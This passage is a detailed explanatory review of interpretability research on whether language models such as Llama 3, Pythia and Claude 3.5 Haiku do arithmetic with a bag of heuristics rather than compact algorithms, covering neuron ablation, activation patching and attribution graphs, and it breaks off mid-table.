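# Evidence that language models compute by bags of heuristics rather than compact algorithms

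## What the claim says and the terms it needs

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and scores every possible next piece of it. Developers train these networks on very large amounts of text and do not program them with rules of arithmetic, yet even fairly small models complete "226 − 68 =" correctly. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the computations inside a network as well as its outputs, tries to explain how. One influential answer is that such models use a "bag of heuristics", a collection of many simple rules that each favour some answers over others and whose contributions add up to the right result, although no single rule determines it.

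Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) proposed this answer in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* after examining four models, two of them versions of Meta's Llama 3. They asked whether the models had learned a general procedure, like the column method children learn, or had memorised sums from their training text, and concluded that they had done neither. A child using the column method to subtract 68 from 226 borrows a ten because 6 is smaller than 8, then works leftwards. Their account of the models includes no such steps. It describes one neuron that responds when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, and 158 gets the highest score because enough neurons raise it.

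This was surprising partly because a model that gets most such problems right seems to be following a method. Researchers had also already found neat mathematical algorithms in small networks that did only modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock), so it was reasonable to expect something similar in larger ones, and some researchers still do. Other work reports that language models add using a compact representation of numbers as positions on circles, which Nikankin and colleagues regard as only part of the explanation.

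### From text to an answer

Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or numbers. In Llama 3, whole numbers up to about 1,000 are single tokens, so "226 − 68 =" reaches the network as four tokens. Borrowing and carrying operate on digits, but the network never receives the digits of 226 separately. Nikankin and colleagues note that a model whose tokenizer splits numbers into single digits might work differently, so part of their finding could be due to the tokenizer.

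The network turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a fixed number of layers, 32 in the smaller of the two Llama 3 models. One run from input to next-token scores is a forward pass. The usual way to describe what happens in between comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each position in the text keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector. A layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). If a position starts with the vector h₀ and the network has L layers, the vector at the end is

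h_L = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + (Attn₂ + MLP₂) + … + (Attn_L + MLP_L)

Nothing overwrites the stream. Information stays in it unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

Attention moves information between positions in the network. An attention head computes weights over the current and earlier positions, takes a weighted mixture of information from their vectors, and adds the result to the vector at the current position. In the subtraction example, the model must produce its answer at the "=" sign, whose vector initially holds no information about 226 or 68. A few heads copy information about those numbers to that position.

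An MLP, by contrast, works on one position at a time. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading it as a store of pattern-and-response pairs. Each MLP neuron has two vectors of its own. Its key, k, determines what the neuron responds to: the product of the key and the residual stream x is a single number, and a simple non-linear function f turns that number into the neuron's activation, which is often zero. Its value, v, is what the neuron adds to the stream, scaled by the activation. For a layer with n neurons the output is

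MLP(x) = f(x·k₁)v₁ + f(x·k₂)v₂ + … + f(x·kₙ)vₙ

Llama 3 and other newer models compute the activation in a slightly more complicated way, but the output is still a weighted sum of fixed vectors.

Geva and colleagues tested this reading on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons in each layer. They sampled 160 neurons, collected the 25 text fragments that activated each one most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. One neuron responded to text ending in the word "substitutes", another to passages about television shows. A typical input activated between a tenth and a half of the neurons in a layer. In at least 68 per cent of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from every neuron's top prediction. The idea that many partial responses can sum to an answer that none of them favours most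 therefore came from work on ordinary prose, before the work on arithmetic.

Neurons have a known weakness as units of explanation because many of them respond to several unrelated things. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives this as a reason to look for other units. It also gives a reason to study neurons anyway: the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, so individual neurons have a special status inside an MLP that no single coordinate of the residual stream has.

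At the end of the forward pass, the model multiplies the final vector at the last position by a matrix with one row per token. This gives each token a logit, a raw score that a further formula converts into a probability. Because the final vector is a sum, each logit is also a sum (apart from a rescaling step that affects all contributions alike). The logit of 158 is the total of what every head and every neuron contributed towards 158. Suppose three neurons are active on "226 − 68 =". One raises the logit of every number from 150 to 180, another does so for every number ending in 8, and the third for every number from 140 to 165. Then 148, 168 and 178 each get two contributions, while 158 gets all three.

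The architecture guarantees this additivity, so it isn't evidence for the bag of heuristics. It would hold just as well for a transformer that carried digits perfectly. The evidence has to come from what the individual contributions respond to and how they depend on one another across layers.

### Finding and testing a mechanism

A circuit is the subset of a network's components that accounts for most of its performance on a given task. For subtraction in Llama 3, it might consist of the few attention heads that copy the two numbers to the "=" position and the later MLPs that process them there. Researchers find circuits by interfering with the network while it runs.

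Ablation means switching a component off, by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many prompts, and recording what gets worse. For example, one might ablate every neuron that responds to an even first number and check whether accuracy falls further on 226 − 68 than on 227 − 68. The choice between zero and the average matters because an average over arithmetic prompts still contains whatever those prompts have in common, such as the fact that a number should come next. Ablating to that average therefore isolates what distinguishes one answer from another.

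In activation patching, the researcher replaces a component's activation with the one it had on a different input. For example, the researcher can save one layer's activation from "21 + 17 =" and insert it while the model processes "226 − 68 =". The model may then give less probability to 158 and more to 38. A large shift means that the layer carries information the answer depends on.

Faithfulness is a measure of how much of the model's performance a proposed circuit keeps once the researcher has ablated everything else. With P as the score for performance,

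faithfulness = (P(circuit) − P(nothing)) / (P(whole model) − P(nothing))

where "nothing" stands for the model with every component ablated. If the whole model scores 1.0, the fully ablated one 0.2 and the circuit alone 0.9, faithfulness is 0.875.

A high faithfulness score shows where the computation happens but not how it works. The entire network, treated as a circuit, scores exactly 1. The score also depends on the choice of prompts. Nikankin and colleagues, like others before them, used only prompts that the model answered correctly, so they found a circuit for its correct answers. Barez and colleagues caution more generally that an analysis can find a real causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. They also distinguish studies that seek one circuit for a whole set of prompts from studies that trace the computation behind a single prompt. Research on arithmetic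 includes both, and a result about one prompt need not hold for the set.

### A table, a set of rules and a procedure

Two whole numbers below 100, such as 47 and 38, can be added in at least three ways. A lookup table stores the answers to all 10,000 such problems and returns the one stored for 47 + 38, which is 85. Column addition adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes 5, carries 1, and adds 4, 3 and 1 to get 8. A bag of heuristics might contain a rule that a number in the forties plus one in the thirties gives something from 70 to 88, a rule that last digits of 7 and 8 give a final 5, and a rule that a number from 45 to 50 plus one from 35 to 40 gives something from 80 to 90. Only 85 satisfies all three rules. Without the third, 75 and 85 would both fit, so that rule replaces the carry here, without passing anything from the units to the tens.

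These methods differ greatly in size. A lookup table for adding two numbers below 1,000 needs a million entries. Column addition needs only the hundred sums of single digits and a rule for carrying, however long the numbers are. Those hundred sums are themselves a small lookup table, which is one reason to treat the contrast between the methods as a matter of degree. The number of heuristics needed depends on their type. Rules about last digits work for numbers of any length, but more rules about ranges are needed as the numbers get larger. With ranges ten wide, there are 100 pairs of ranges for numbers below 100 and 10,000 for numbers below 1,000, so the bag must either grow or use wider ranges, which produce more ties.

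A lookup table has no answer for numbers longer than those it covers. A bag of heuristics would tend to get the last digit and the rough magnitude right but the middle digits wrong. Column addition still works on longer numbers, but it takes one step per digit, which is a problem for a network with a fixed number of layers.

Errors are especially useful evidence because anyone who can query a model can collect them. In a lookup table, a corrupted entry doesn't affect its neighbours, so the mistakes should show no arithmetical pattern. A column adder that drops its carries gets a two-digit sum wrong exactly when the last digits add up to ten or more, and it is always off by ten. A bag of heuristics fails where its rules are weak or disagree, often near the edge of a range. Telling these mechanisms apart takes the pattern of errors over many problems, because a single wrong answer such as 47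 + 38 = 75 could come from a dropped carry or from a missing rule about ranges.

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, looked for such a pattern in a neighbouring task. They asked seven models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. These two lengths are close, and comparing only the numerals gives the wrong answer, while comparing only the units gives the right one. The models did well when the quantities were far apart and much worse when they were close, with errors concentrated where numeral and unit cancelled out. For one Qwen3 model on metric lengths, a simple regression that used only which numeral was larger and which unit was larger explained 82 per cent of the variation in the model's preference. The true difference in size, on a logarithmic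 scale, explained 69 per cent. On close comparisons the figures were 76 and 2 per cent, though some of this wider gap is to be expected because the true difference hardly varies there.

Sasaki and colleagues formally define a heuristic as a rule that disagrees with the correct rule on at least one input. Taken literally, this definition would also cover a column adder with a single bug, so it cannot separate heuristics from algorithms without some further condition on size and reuse. They model the network's preference as a weighted sum of heuristics, and note that a good fit does not uniquely identify the mechanism.

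### Whether there is an algorithmic level

The dispute about algorithms draws on a distinction that the neuroscientist David Marr made in his book *Vision* (1982). Marr argued that fully understanding an information-processing device requires describing it at three levels, and he used a cash register as his example. The computational level describes what the device does and why. A cash register adds because the rules people expect a shop bill to follow are the rules of addition. For example, the order of the goods does not change the total, and returning an item cancels its price. The algorithmic level describes the representation the device uses and the steps it follows. The cash register uses Arabic numerals and adds from the right, carrying whenever a column exceeds 9. The implementation level describes the physical parts, which may be mechanical or electronic. The levels are only loosely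 connected, so a child with a pencil may use the same algorithm as the cash register, and two devices that both add may use different ones. Devices that use different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways at the limits of their performance.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies this scheme to language models and places weights, neurons, circuits and activation patching at the level of implementation. By that classification, most of the evidence about arithmetic comes from the implementation level, but the disputed conclusion concerns the algorithmic level above it. Marr urged "extreme caution" in drawing conclusions about algorithms from recordings of nerve cells.

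One reading of the arithmetic findings is that language models have no algorithmic level. A forward pass consists of tensor operations (matrix multiplications and simple non-linear functions on arrays of numbers), and no shorter account in terms of representations and steps is true of it. "Bag of heuristics" would then mean that the model has no method. Another reading is that the model has an algorithm messier than the textbook one, with many rules running in parallel and perhaps with representations other than digits. Marr's scheme allows this because it counts both parallel and serial procedures as algorithms. In practice, the way to decide between the readings is to test whether some description much shorter than the weights predicts what the network does, both on new inputs and under intervention. The theory of causal abstraction makes this requirement precise.

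Most of the evidence on this question concerns answers given in a single forward pass, without written working or tools such as a calculator. A model that writes out its working runs a new forward pass for every token and takes its own earlier text as input, so the text may follow a procedure that no single pass contains. Sasaki and colleagues saw signs of this in a Qwen3 model designed to reason at length before answering. When comparing quantities, the model often converted the units explicitly in its output, though for easy comparisons it might just write that one quantity was sufficiently larger. The models in these studies are also old or fairly small. Nikankin and colleagues examined models from the GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3 families, which date from 2021 to 2024, and the largest model that Sasaki and colleagues tested has 32 billion parameters. All of them are well behind the frontier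 of late 2026, and Ku and colleagues point out that researchers outside the companies cannot obtain the weights of many leading systems.

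## Removing neurons: arithmetic in Llama and Pythia models

Nikankin and colleagues posted their study in October 2024 and published it in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. At about the same time, other researchers described a small network trained on the board game Othello as a bag of heuristics. Heuristics are more surprising in arithmetic, because rules of thumb are enough to find the legal moves in a game like Othello, but no single rule of thumb answers every sum.

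They studied four models as the developers had released them, with no extra training on arithmetic: Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3 with 70 billion, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Each problem had two whole numbers from 0 to 300 and one of four operators, with division rounded down so that 45 ÷ 4 gives 11. The answer also had to be a single token, which ruled out negative answers and capped the rest at about 1,000 for Llama 3 and 520 for the other two. The models differed widely in how many of these problems they got right (in per cent):

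| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97 | 96 | 84 | 92 |
| Llama 3 70B | 97 | 99 | 99 | 73 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30 | 4 | 27 | 75 |
| GPT-J | 23 | 9 | 46 | 64 |

The division scores overstate the ability of the two weaker models, because half of the permitted division problems have the answer 0. Restricting the search to correctly answered problems removes few problems for Llama 3 8B but 96 per cent of the subtractions for Pythia, so any mechanism found for Pythia's subtraction explains its rare successes and not what it usually does. The two Llama models therefore provide the better evidence.

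### Narrowing the search to 3,200 neurons

To find the circuit, Nikankin and colleagues took each attention head and each MLP layer, at each position in the prompt, and patched in its activation from a different problem. When they patched from 21 + 17 into 226 − 68, for example, they scored the effect as

E = ½ × [ (P\*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P\*(158)) / P\*(158) ]

where P is a probability before the patch and P\* the same probability after it. Suppose a patch raises the probability of 38 from 0.001 to 0.1 and cuts that of 158 from 0.9 to 0.3. The two fractions are then 99 and 2, and E is 50.5. The measure gives most weight to the new answer's rise from almost nothing, but scoring by logits picked out the same components.

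MLP layers had larger effects than attention heads. In Llama 3 8B, three heads served all four operators. One copied the operator to the "=" position, another copied the first number there, and the third copied the second number. Six heads in total were enough for addition, subtraction or division, while multiplication needed 20. The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96 and was lowest for multiplication, at 0.90. These scores are less impressive because the circuit at this stage still contained every MLP layer, and these layers hold most of the network's parameters.

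Unlike later layers, the first MLP layer processes each number before attention has combined them, and its important neurons respond to simple properties of that number. One responds to numbers near 17 or 170, another to numbers above 100, and a third to numbers that end in 8. So the first layer recovers some information about the digits of a number like 226, even though the tokenizer encodes it as a single token.

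To find where the answer appears, the researchers then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the answer from the network's internal vector, at every layer and position. The probes succeeded only at the "=" position, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards. No attention head beyond that layer mattered for addition or subtraction, so the MLPs in the second half of the network must be producing the answer.

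Nikankin and colleagues patched the neurons of those MLPs one by one and found that very few had a large effect. When they kept the 200 most important neurons in each layer, about 1.5 per cent, and set the rest to their average values, the model still got its arithmetic right. That is 3,200 neurons for each operator over 16 layers. For an average pair of operators, 54 per cent of the neurons important to either one were important to both. The researchers considered this different enough to treat the operators as four separate circuits, though the circuits share many neurons.

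### What the neurons respond to

An MLP layer's output is the sum of aₙvₙ over its neurons, 14,336 of them in Llama 3 8B, where aₙ is the activation of neuron n and vₙ is its value vector. In Llama models, each activation is the product of two terms that depend on the residual stream x, aₙ = σ(x·gₙ) × (x·kₙ), where gₙ and kₙ are the neuron's fixed vectors and σ is a non-linear function. If u₁₅₈ is the row of the output matrix for the token 158, neuron n adds roughly aₙ(vₙ·u₁₅₈) to the logit of 158. Describing a neuron therefore requires knowing which problems make aₙ large and which numbers' logits vₙ raises. The researchers plotted aₙ for every pair of numbers on a grid to find the first, and used the logit lens, which applies the output matrix directly to a vector from inside the network, to find the second.

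Many of the grids showed stripes, bands or lattices that a person can put into words. Nikankin and colleagues sorted them into five types:

- Range rules cover numbers in an interval, such as answers from 150 to 180.
- Remainder rules cover numbers that leave a given remainder on division, such as answers divisible by 8.
- Digit-pattern rules cover numbers with certain digits in certain places, such as answers with a 6 in the tens place.
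- Identical-operand rules apply when both numbers are the same. In subtraction, a neuron of this type raises the logit of 0.
- Multiple-answer rules, which occur only in division, raise a small unrelated set of answers, such as 4, 5 and 7.

The first three types can apply to either of the two numbers or to the answer. Nikankin and colleagues call a heuristic direct when the neuron's activation depends on both numbers and its value vector favours the matching answers. For example, one neuron in layer 31 responds to additions with sums in the 250s and most strongly favours 254, 255 and 253. In an indirect heuristic, the activation depends on only one number, and the value vector often doesn't favour any sensible answer. One neuron in layer 16 responds when the second number in a subtraction ends in 8, and it most strongly favours 369, 271 and 761. Later layers presumably use its output as a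 feature.

The problem 226 − 68 activates the real neuron for answers from 150 to 180 and neurons for an even first number. It also fits rules for answers that end in 8 and for answers that leave remainder 2 when divided by 3. The table assigns invented strengths to three of these rules and adds them up for each of four candidate answers.

| Candidate | From 150 to 180 (+1.0) | Ends in 8 (+0.8) | Remainder 2 on division by 3 (+0.5) | Total |
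|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| 168 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 152 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 188 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |

A lead of 0.5 makes 158 only about 1.6 times as probable as 168, since probability grows exponentially with the logit. With ten neurons of each kind, the lead is 5 and 158 becomes about 150 times as probable. The combination works because numbers that end in 8 and leave remainder 2 on division by 3 occur once in every 30, so a range about 30 wide contains only one of them. A few remainders and a rough magnitude can therefore identify any answer, so a set of rules like this is less haphazard than the word "bag" suggests.

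The account doesn't fully explain the subtraction in this example. A neuron that responds when the *answer* lies between 150 and 180 has in effect already done an approximate subtraction, and one that responds to answers ending in 8 has done an exact subtraction on the last digits. Identifying these rules doesn't explain how the model gets this information about the answer from 226 and 68. Range rules are fairly easy to explain, because a neuron can weight one number positively and the other negatively and respond to the difference. Last-digit rules are harder to explain, because 6 − 8 has to wrap round to 8. This wrapping is a large part of the arithmetic, and it happens before the rule fires.

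### Matching neurons to rules

To show that such neurons are typical, Nikankin and colleagues used a program to compare every important neuron with every rule. The program scored a neuron on each problem by its activation, multiplied for direct heuristics by the boost the value vector gives to the correct answer. For a rule that covered k problems, it then picked the k problems on which the neuron scored highest and counted how many the rule covered. An overlap of 60 per cent or more counted as a match, and a neuron could match several rules. By this test, 91 per cent of the 3,200 neurons for each operator implemented at least one heuristic.

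The test is stricter for some rules than for others. Of the roughly 90,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 300, a tenth have sums that end in 8. A neuron with no connection to a rule for those sums would overlap with it by about 10 per cent, so an overlap of 60 per cent is strong evidence of a connection. But half the problems have an even first number, so an unconnected neuron would overlap with a rule for those problems by about 50 per cent, and a weak preference for even numbers would be enough to pass. The researchers had no list of true matches, so they chose the threshold by estimating the false matches and misses by hand.

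People also chose the rules, after looking at the grids, and Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that this may impose human categories on the network. Some labels fit only loosely. The program labelled one subtraction neuron in layer 29 as a rule for answers divisible by 8, but the ten numbers the neuron raises most, starting with 192, 384 and 288, are all divisible by 16. The list of rules contained no remainders for 16. A neuron that fits a remainder rule could also be part of a representation of numbers as positions on circles. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) explains addition this way in GPT-J, one of the same four models. So the 91 per cent figure shows that short descriptions fit most of the neurons fairly well, but not that these are the best descriptions or that the neurons are independent of one another.

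### Removing the rules

Two knockout experiments tested whether the neurons labelled with a heuristic affect the model's answers to the problems that heuristic covers. In the first, Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons for one heuristic at a time to zero, then tested the model on 100 problems that the heuristic covered and 100 that it did not. Accuracy on the covered problems fell by an average of 29 points, from 95 per cent. For most heuristics, accuracy fell less on the other problems.

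Accuracy is about 66 per cent after a whole rule is removed, as one would expect if many rules support each answer. In the toy table above, 158 still ranks first without the remainder rule for 3 if any other rule separates it from 168 and 178. The researchers give this explanation and a second one, that many neurons fail to respond to some of the problems their rule should cover.

In the second experiment, the researchers took a single problem, listed the heuristics that should apply to it, and removed the neurons that best matched those heuristics. For comparison, they removed the same number of neurons that belonged to other heuristics. Removing the relevant neurons reduced accuracy much more in all four models, most clearly in Llama 3 70B. The labels and the problem are therefore enough to predict which neurons the model needs, which is the best evidence that the labels describe something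 real.

The comparison is weaker evidence for a bag of heuristics in particular. Neurons whose rules do not cover a problem are mostly inactive on it, so removing them changes little. Any mechanism whose neurons respond selectively to certain numbers, including one with a compact mathematical form, would produce the same contrast.

Both experiments also rank neurons by the effect of each one alone, which can underrate neurons that back one another up. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found a clear case of this in Llama 3.1 8B, outside arithmetic. Six neurons make the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". The researchers switched off almost every other MLP neuron in the same six layers and measured how far the model's predictions moved from normal. The shift was 0.06 with all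 six neurons and 4.56 without them. Removing any one of the six left it between 0.06 and 0.07, even though one of them could produce most of the group's effect alone. A ranking based on single removals under those conditions would have rated all six as nearly useless. But in another group, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron was enough to ruin the prediction.

Nobody has shown how much of this redundancy exists among the arithmetic neurons. The 3,200 neurons that Nikankin and colleagues kept are enough for the task, so none of the neurons they left out is indispensable. Some groups of the excluded neurons may still be able to do part of the same work.

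### Wrong answers and earlier versions of Pythia

If a model does arithmetic with a bag of heuristics, the heuristics should also explain its errors. Nikankin and colleagues considered two possible explanations, that a problem matches too few heuristics or that the matching neurons respond too weakly. They compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong matched more heuristic neurons on average, which counts against the first explanation. The neurons' total boost to the correct answer was slightly lower on those problems, which fits the second.

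This is weak support because the difference was slight, the sample was small, and the total covers only the correct answer. A model answers 168 to 226 − 68 because 168 scored higher than the correct answer, 158, so the useful quantity is the gap between their scores. A strong test would use the neurons to predict which wrong answer the model gives.

Nikankin and colleagues also studied how the heuristics develop during training, using the saved copies of Pythia, called checkpoints, that its developers released. They examined one every 10,000 steps, from step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic, to the end of training at step 143,000. The share of the final heuristic neurons already in place rose gradually. At each checkpoint, these neurons accounted for an average of 79 per cent of what all the heuristic neurons contributed, and the rest came from heuristic neurons that did not last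 to the end.

To look for a competing mechanism, Nikankin and colleagues repeated the second knockout experiment at every Pythia checkpoint. Removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero each time. If Pythia had once used a separate procedure elsewhere in the network, it should have kept some accuracy. In their summary of the work, they say this result makes another, algorithm-based mechanism "unlikely".

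That conclusion rules out only a procedure that uses different neurons, since removing these neurons would also destroy a procedure that shares them. The analysis also does not cover the first 23,000 training steps, and the model it examines ends training with 30 per cent accuracy on addition and 4 per cent on subtraction. It is not surprising to find no neat algorithm in such a model, and the better-performing Llama models had no comparable analysis.

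### Whether the rules have an order

Nikankin and colleagues describe the mechanism as an "unordered combination" of heuristic types. Logits are sums in any transformer, so the more interesting claim is that the heuristics do not build on one another. If so, a neuron in layer 24 would respond the same way regardless of what the neurons in layer 17 had done. None of their experiments tests this claim. Both knockout experiments remove neurons from many layers at once and measure only the final answer, so they cannot separate a neuron's direct boost to the answer from any effect it has through later neurons.

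Their other findings suggest at least some order. First-layer neurons represent each number separately, attention heads then combine these representations, and the heuristic neurons act only after that. The indirect heuristic neurons write features for "downstream processing" by later components. The examples that the researchers drew at random for addition and subtraction fit this picture. Three of the four neurons from layers 16 and 17 have rules about the two numbers in the problem, while all four from layers 29 to 31 have rules about the answer. Eight neurons are weak evidence, but this is the pattern one would expect if later rules use the output of earlier ones.

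A direct test would be to remove the indirect neurons in layers 16 to 18 and record whether the answer-range neurons in layer 24 still respond to the same problems. A second version would remove the same neurons but hold all later ones at their original activations, so that only the direct boost from the removed neurons is lost. If the rules are unordered, the two kinds of removal should do about the same damage. Until someone does this, "unordered" describes only how the contributions add up at the end, and the independence of the rules is an assumption.

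Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, traced the order of the steps by applying the logit lens to the residual stream after every attention and MLP layer. Their main model was GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 44 layers and got 97 per cent of sums below 100 right and 79 per cent of larger ones. Number tokens began to gain probability around layer 9. For small sums the correct answer appeared from about layer 26, and for larger ones only around layers 35 to 40, becoming the top prediction in the last layer. The two numbers in the problem showed up after attention layers but never among the top predictions after MLP layers. This agrees well with the Llama results, in which attention brings the inputs to the last position and late MLPs produce the answer. In GPT-2 XL, which can hardly add, attention and MLP layers looked alike.

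Baeumel and colleagues, however, interpret their results differently. In 64 per cent of cases, only one of the two numbers appeared as a top prediction. They take this as a sign that the model works like a function, with one number as the argument and the other gradually transformed into the result, which would be an ordered process. But the logit lens detects only information that already looks like an output token. In large additions, the plus sign first appeared reliably at layer 37, yet when they replaced the attention output at layer 14 with the one from a subtraction, the probability of the correct sum fell by more than 30 per cent. The operator thus had an effect long before the lens reliably detected it. The same may be true of the missing number, since separate heads in Llama 3 copy both numbers.

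They also tried problems with three numbers, such as 75 + 16 − 48. GPT-NeoX-20B got at most 12 per cent of these right, and in 62 per cent of cases no more than one of the three numbers appeared. Rules fitted to pairs of numbers would fail on these problems, but so would a two-number procedure that the model cannot run twice in one forward pass. The study therefore supports the general layout of the circuit but doesn't settle whether the model uses heuristics or a more orderly process.

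### The same neurons in symbols, words and code

There were early signs that a model reuses heuristics across "7 × 23 =", a word problem about 7 boxes of 23 apples, and a line of Python. One might expect it to have learned different ones for each if the heuristics were unrelated habits. *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, 2023) ranked units in an MLP layer of GPT-J by their effect on arithmetic. Half of the top 400 were the same whether the problem used digits or number words, while chance would give about 10 per cent.

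Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested this in much more detail on Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They wrote each problem in symbols, as a word problem and in Python code, found the most important neurons for each format separately, and kept those that appeared on all three lists. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and declined further down the ranking. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the answer became readable at layer 19 in every format.

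They then kept only the shared neurons in the late MLPs. Performance on addition and subtraction came close to the full model's at around 100 to 500 neurons per layer, while performance on multiplication and division improved more slowly as more neurons were kept. Removing the shared neurons quickly reduced performance, but removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. Both tests left attention and the early layers intact, so the results apply to the stage that produces the answer, not the stage that reads the problem.

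Naganna and colleagues also tested problems that a model solved in one format and failed in another. They copied the activations of the shared neurons at the last position from the successful run into the failed one. Doing this for about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97 per cent of the failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85 per cent of the failed multiplications. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the failures come from different activation states of one circuit, not from different circuits.

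The successful run was solving the same problem with the same two numbers, so by the late layers its activations already contained the answer, and copying them transferred that answer to the failing run. The repair rate therefore shows that the model represents answers in a common form that works in any of the formats, but not that the failing run was close to finding the answer itself.

The 1-billion-parameter model solved 21 per cent of the multiplications written as symbols and 73 per cent of the same ones written as code. Its weights therefore contain what it needs for many of these problems, but the symbolic prompt often fails to activate it. This fits the finding that wrong answers in Llama 3 8B came with plenty of matching neurons but slightly weak support. It fits less well with the suggestion by Nikankin and colleagues that better arithmetic may require fundamental changes to training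 and architecture.

The labels carried over less well than the neurons. Naganna and colleagues used the same matching test and 60 per cent threshold to check whether a shared neuron received the same set of rule types in all three formats. On average 30.6 per cent did, ranging from 20.1 per cent for multiplication to 53.9 per cent for addition. Chance would give about 3 per cent, and partial agreement was much higher, so the labels are not arbitrary. Still, most of the shared neurons are interchangeable between formats but get somewhat different labels in each, which suggests that the labels capture only part of what the neurons do. For addition in the 8-billion-parameter model, nearly four-fifths of the labels described the answer rather than the two numbers being added, so most of them leave unexplained how the model gets from the numbers to the answer.

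The rules are connected because they belong to a common unit that the model reuses, which takes numbers from many kinds of text and returns an answer in a standard form, like a subroutine in a program. Some of the evidence comes from ordinary prose. Shilov and colleagues searched ten million passages for neurons that tend to matter together and found a group of eight in layers 18 and 19 that helps with addition. In a passage about 43 active cases, 40 of them at the border, the model predicts "three" next, but without the eight neurons it predicts "four". In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found 28 neurons in layer 18 that the same model uses both for sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours.

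However, a neuron that is reused across formats may not be reused across numbers. A neuron for answers from 150 to 180 can serve symbols, stories and code equally well without helping with 340 + 275. A compact algorithm needs parts that work over the whole range of inputs, but a large lookup table shared by many programs would pass every test that Naganna and colleagues ran, even without such parts.

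Groups of neurons that each handle one part of any answer would be better evidence of internal organisation. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) report such groups for separate digit positions in *Modular Arithmetic*. When they copied the activations of the units-digit group from a run on 261 + 512 = 773 into a run on 347 + 231 = 578, the model answered 573, so only the last digit changed. This resembles column addition more than a set of unrelated rules would, and it makes the absence of separate digit tokens seem less decisive. But neither sum involves a carry, so the example doesn't show whether the group for one digit passes anything to the next.

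## Tracing features: two parallel pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Ranking neurons by importance shows which ones an answer depends on, but not how information passes between them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried to trace these connections in two papers published in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. According to both papers, the model adds 36 and 59 by estimating the answer's rough size, separately looking up its last digit, and combining the two.

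### A copy of the model made of features

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of Haiku's MLP layers using units called features in place of neurons. A feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Training penalised feature activity, so few features are active at once, which tends to make each one easier to interpret. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

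The copy is imperfect, with a reconstruction error of about 22 per cent for Haiku. To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore add a correction wherever the copy and the original differ, and they reuse the original model's attention weights for that prompt. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as Haiku. With attention fixed, a source feature s with activation a(s) contributes a(s) × w(s, t) to a later feature t, where w(s, t) is a fixed weight. Feature t becomes active if the sum of these contributions passes a threshold.

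An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows between features, from the prompt to the answer. Even for a short prompt, the full graph can have millions of arrows, so the researchers remove the least influential parts and group similar features by hand. They treat the remaining graph as a hypothesis, because the copy could reach the same output through different steps than the real model. To test it, they reverse the sign of a group of features in the real model and check whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

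Arithmetic features are unusually easy to label. The researchers gave the model the prompt "calc: a+b=" for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded each feature's activation at the "=" sign. They plotted each feature's 10,000 activations on a grid with one number on each axis, as Nikankin and colleagues had done for neurons. In these operand plots, a feature for one exact sum appears as a thin diagonal line, and a feature for an approximate sum appears as a broad diagonal band. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 appears as evenly spaced points.

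For two-digit addition, the plot describes a feature's behaviour completely. It also exposed mistakes in labels that Ameisen and colleagues had based on ordinary text alone. They had labelled a feature for 6 + 9 as one for any sum ending in 5, because a 5 usually followed. The plots distinguish the two, since a feature for any sum ending in 5 would also respond to 7 + 8.

### How the model adds 36 and 59

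In the graph for "calc: 36+59=", information about the two numbers reaches the "=" position and divides into paths. Lindsey and colleagues show these two:

| Stage | Size of the sum | Last digit of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| One number | Add something near 57 | Add something ending in 9 |
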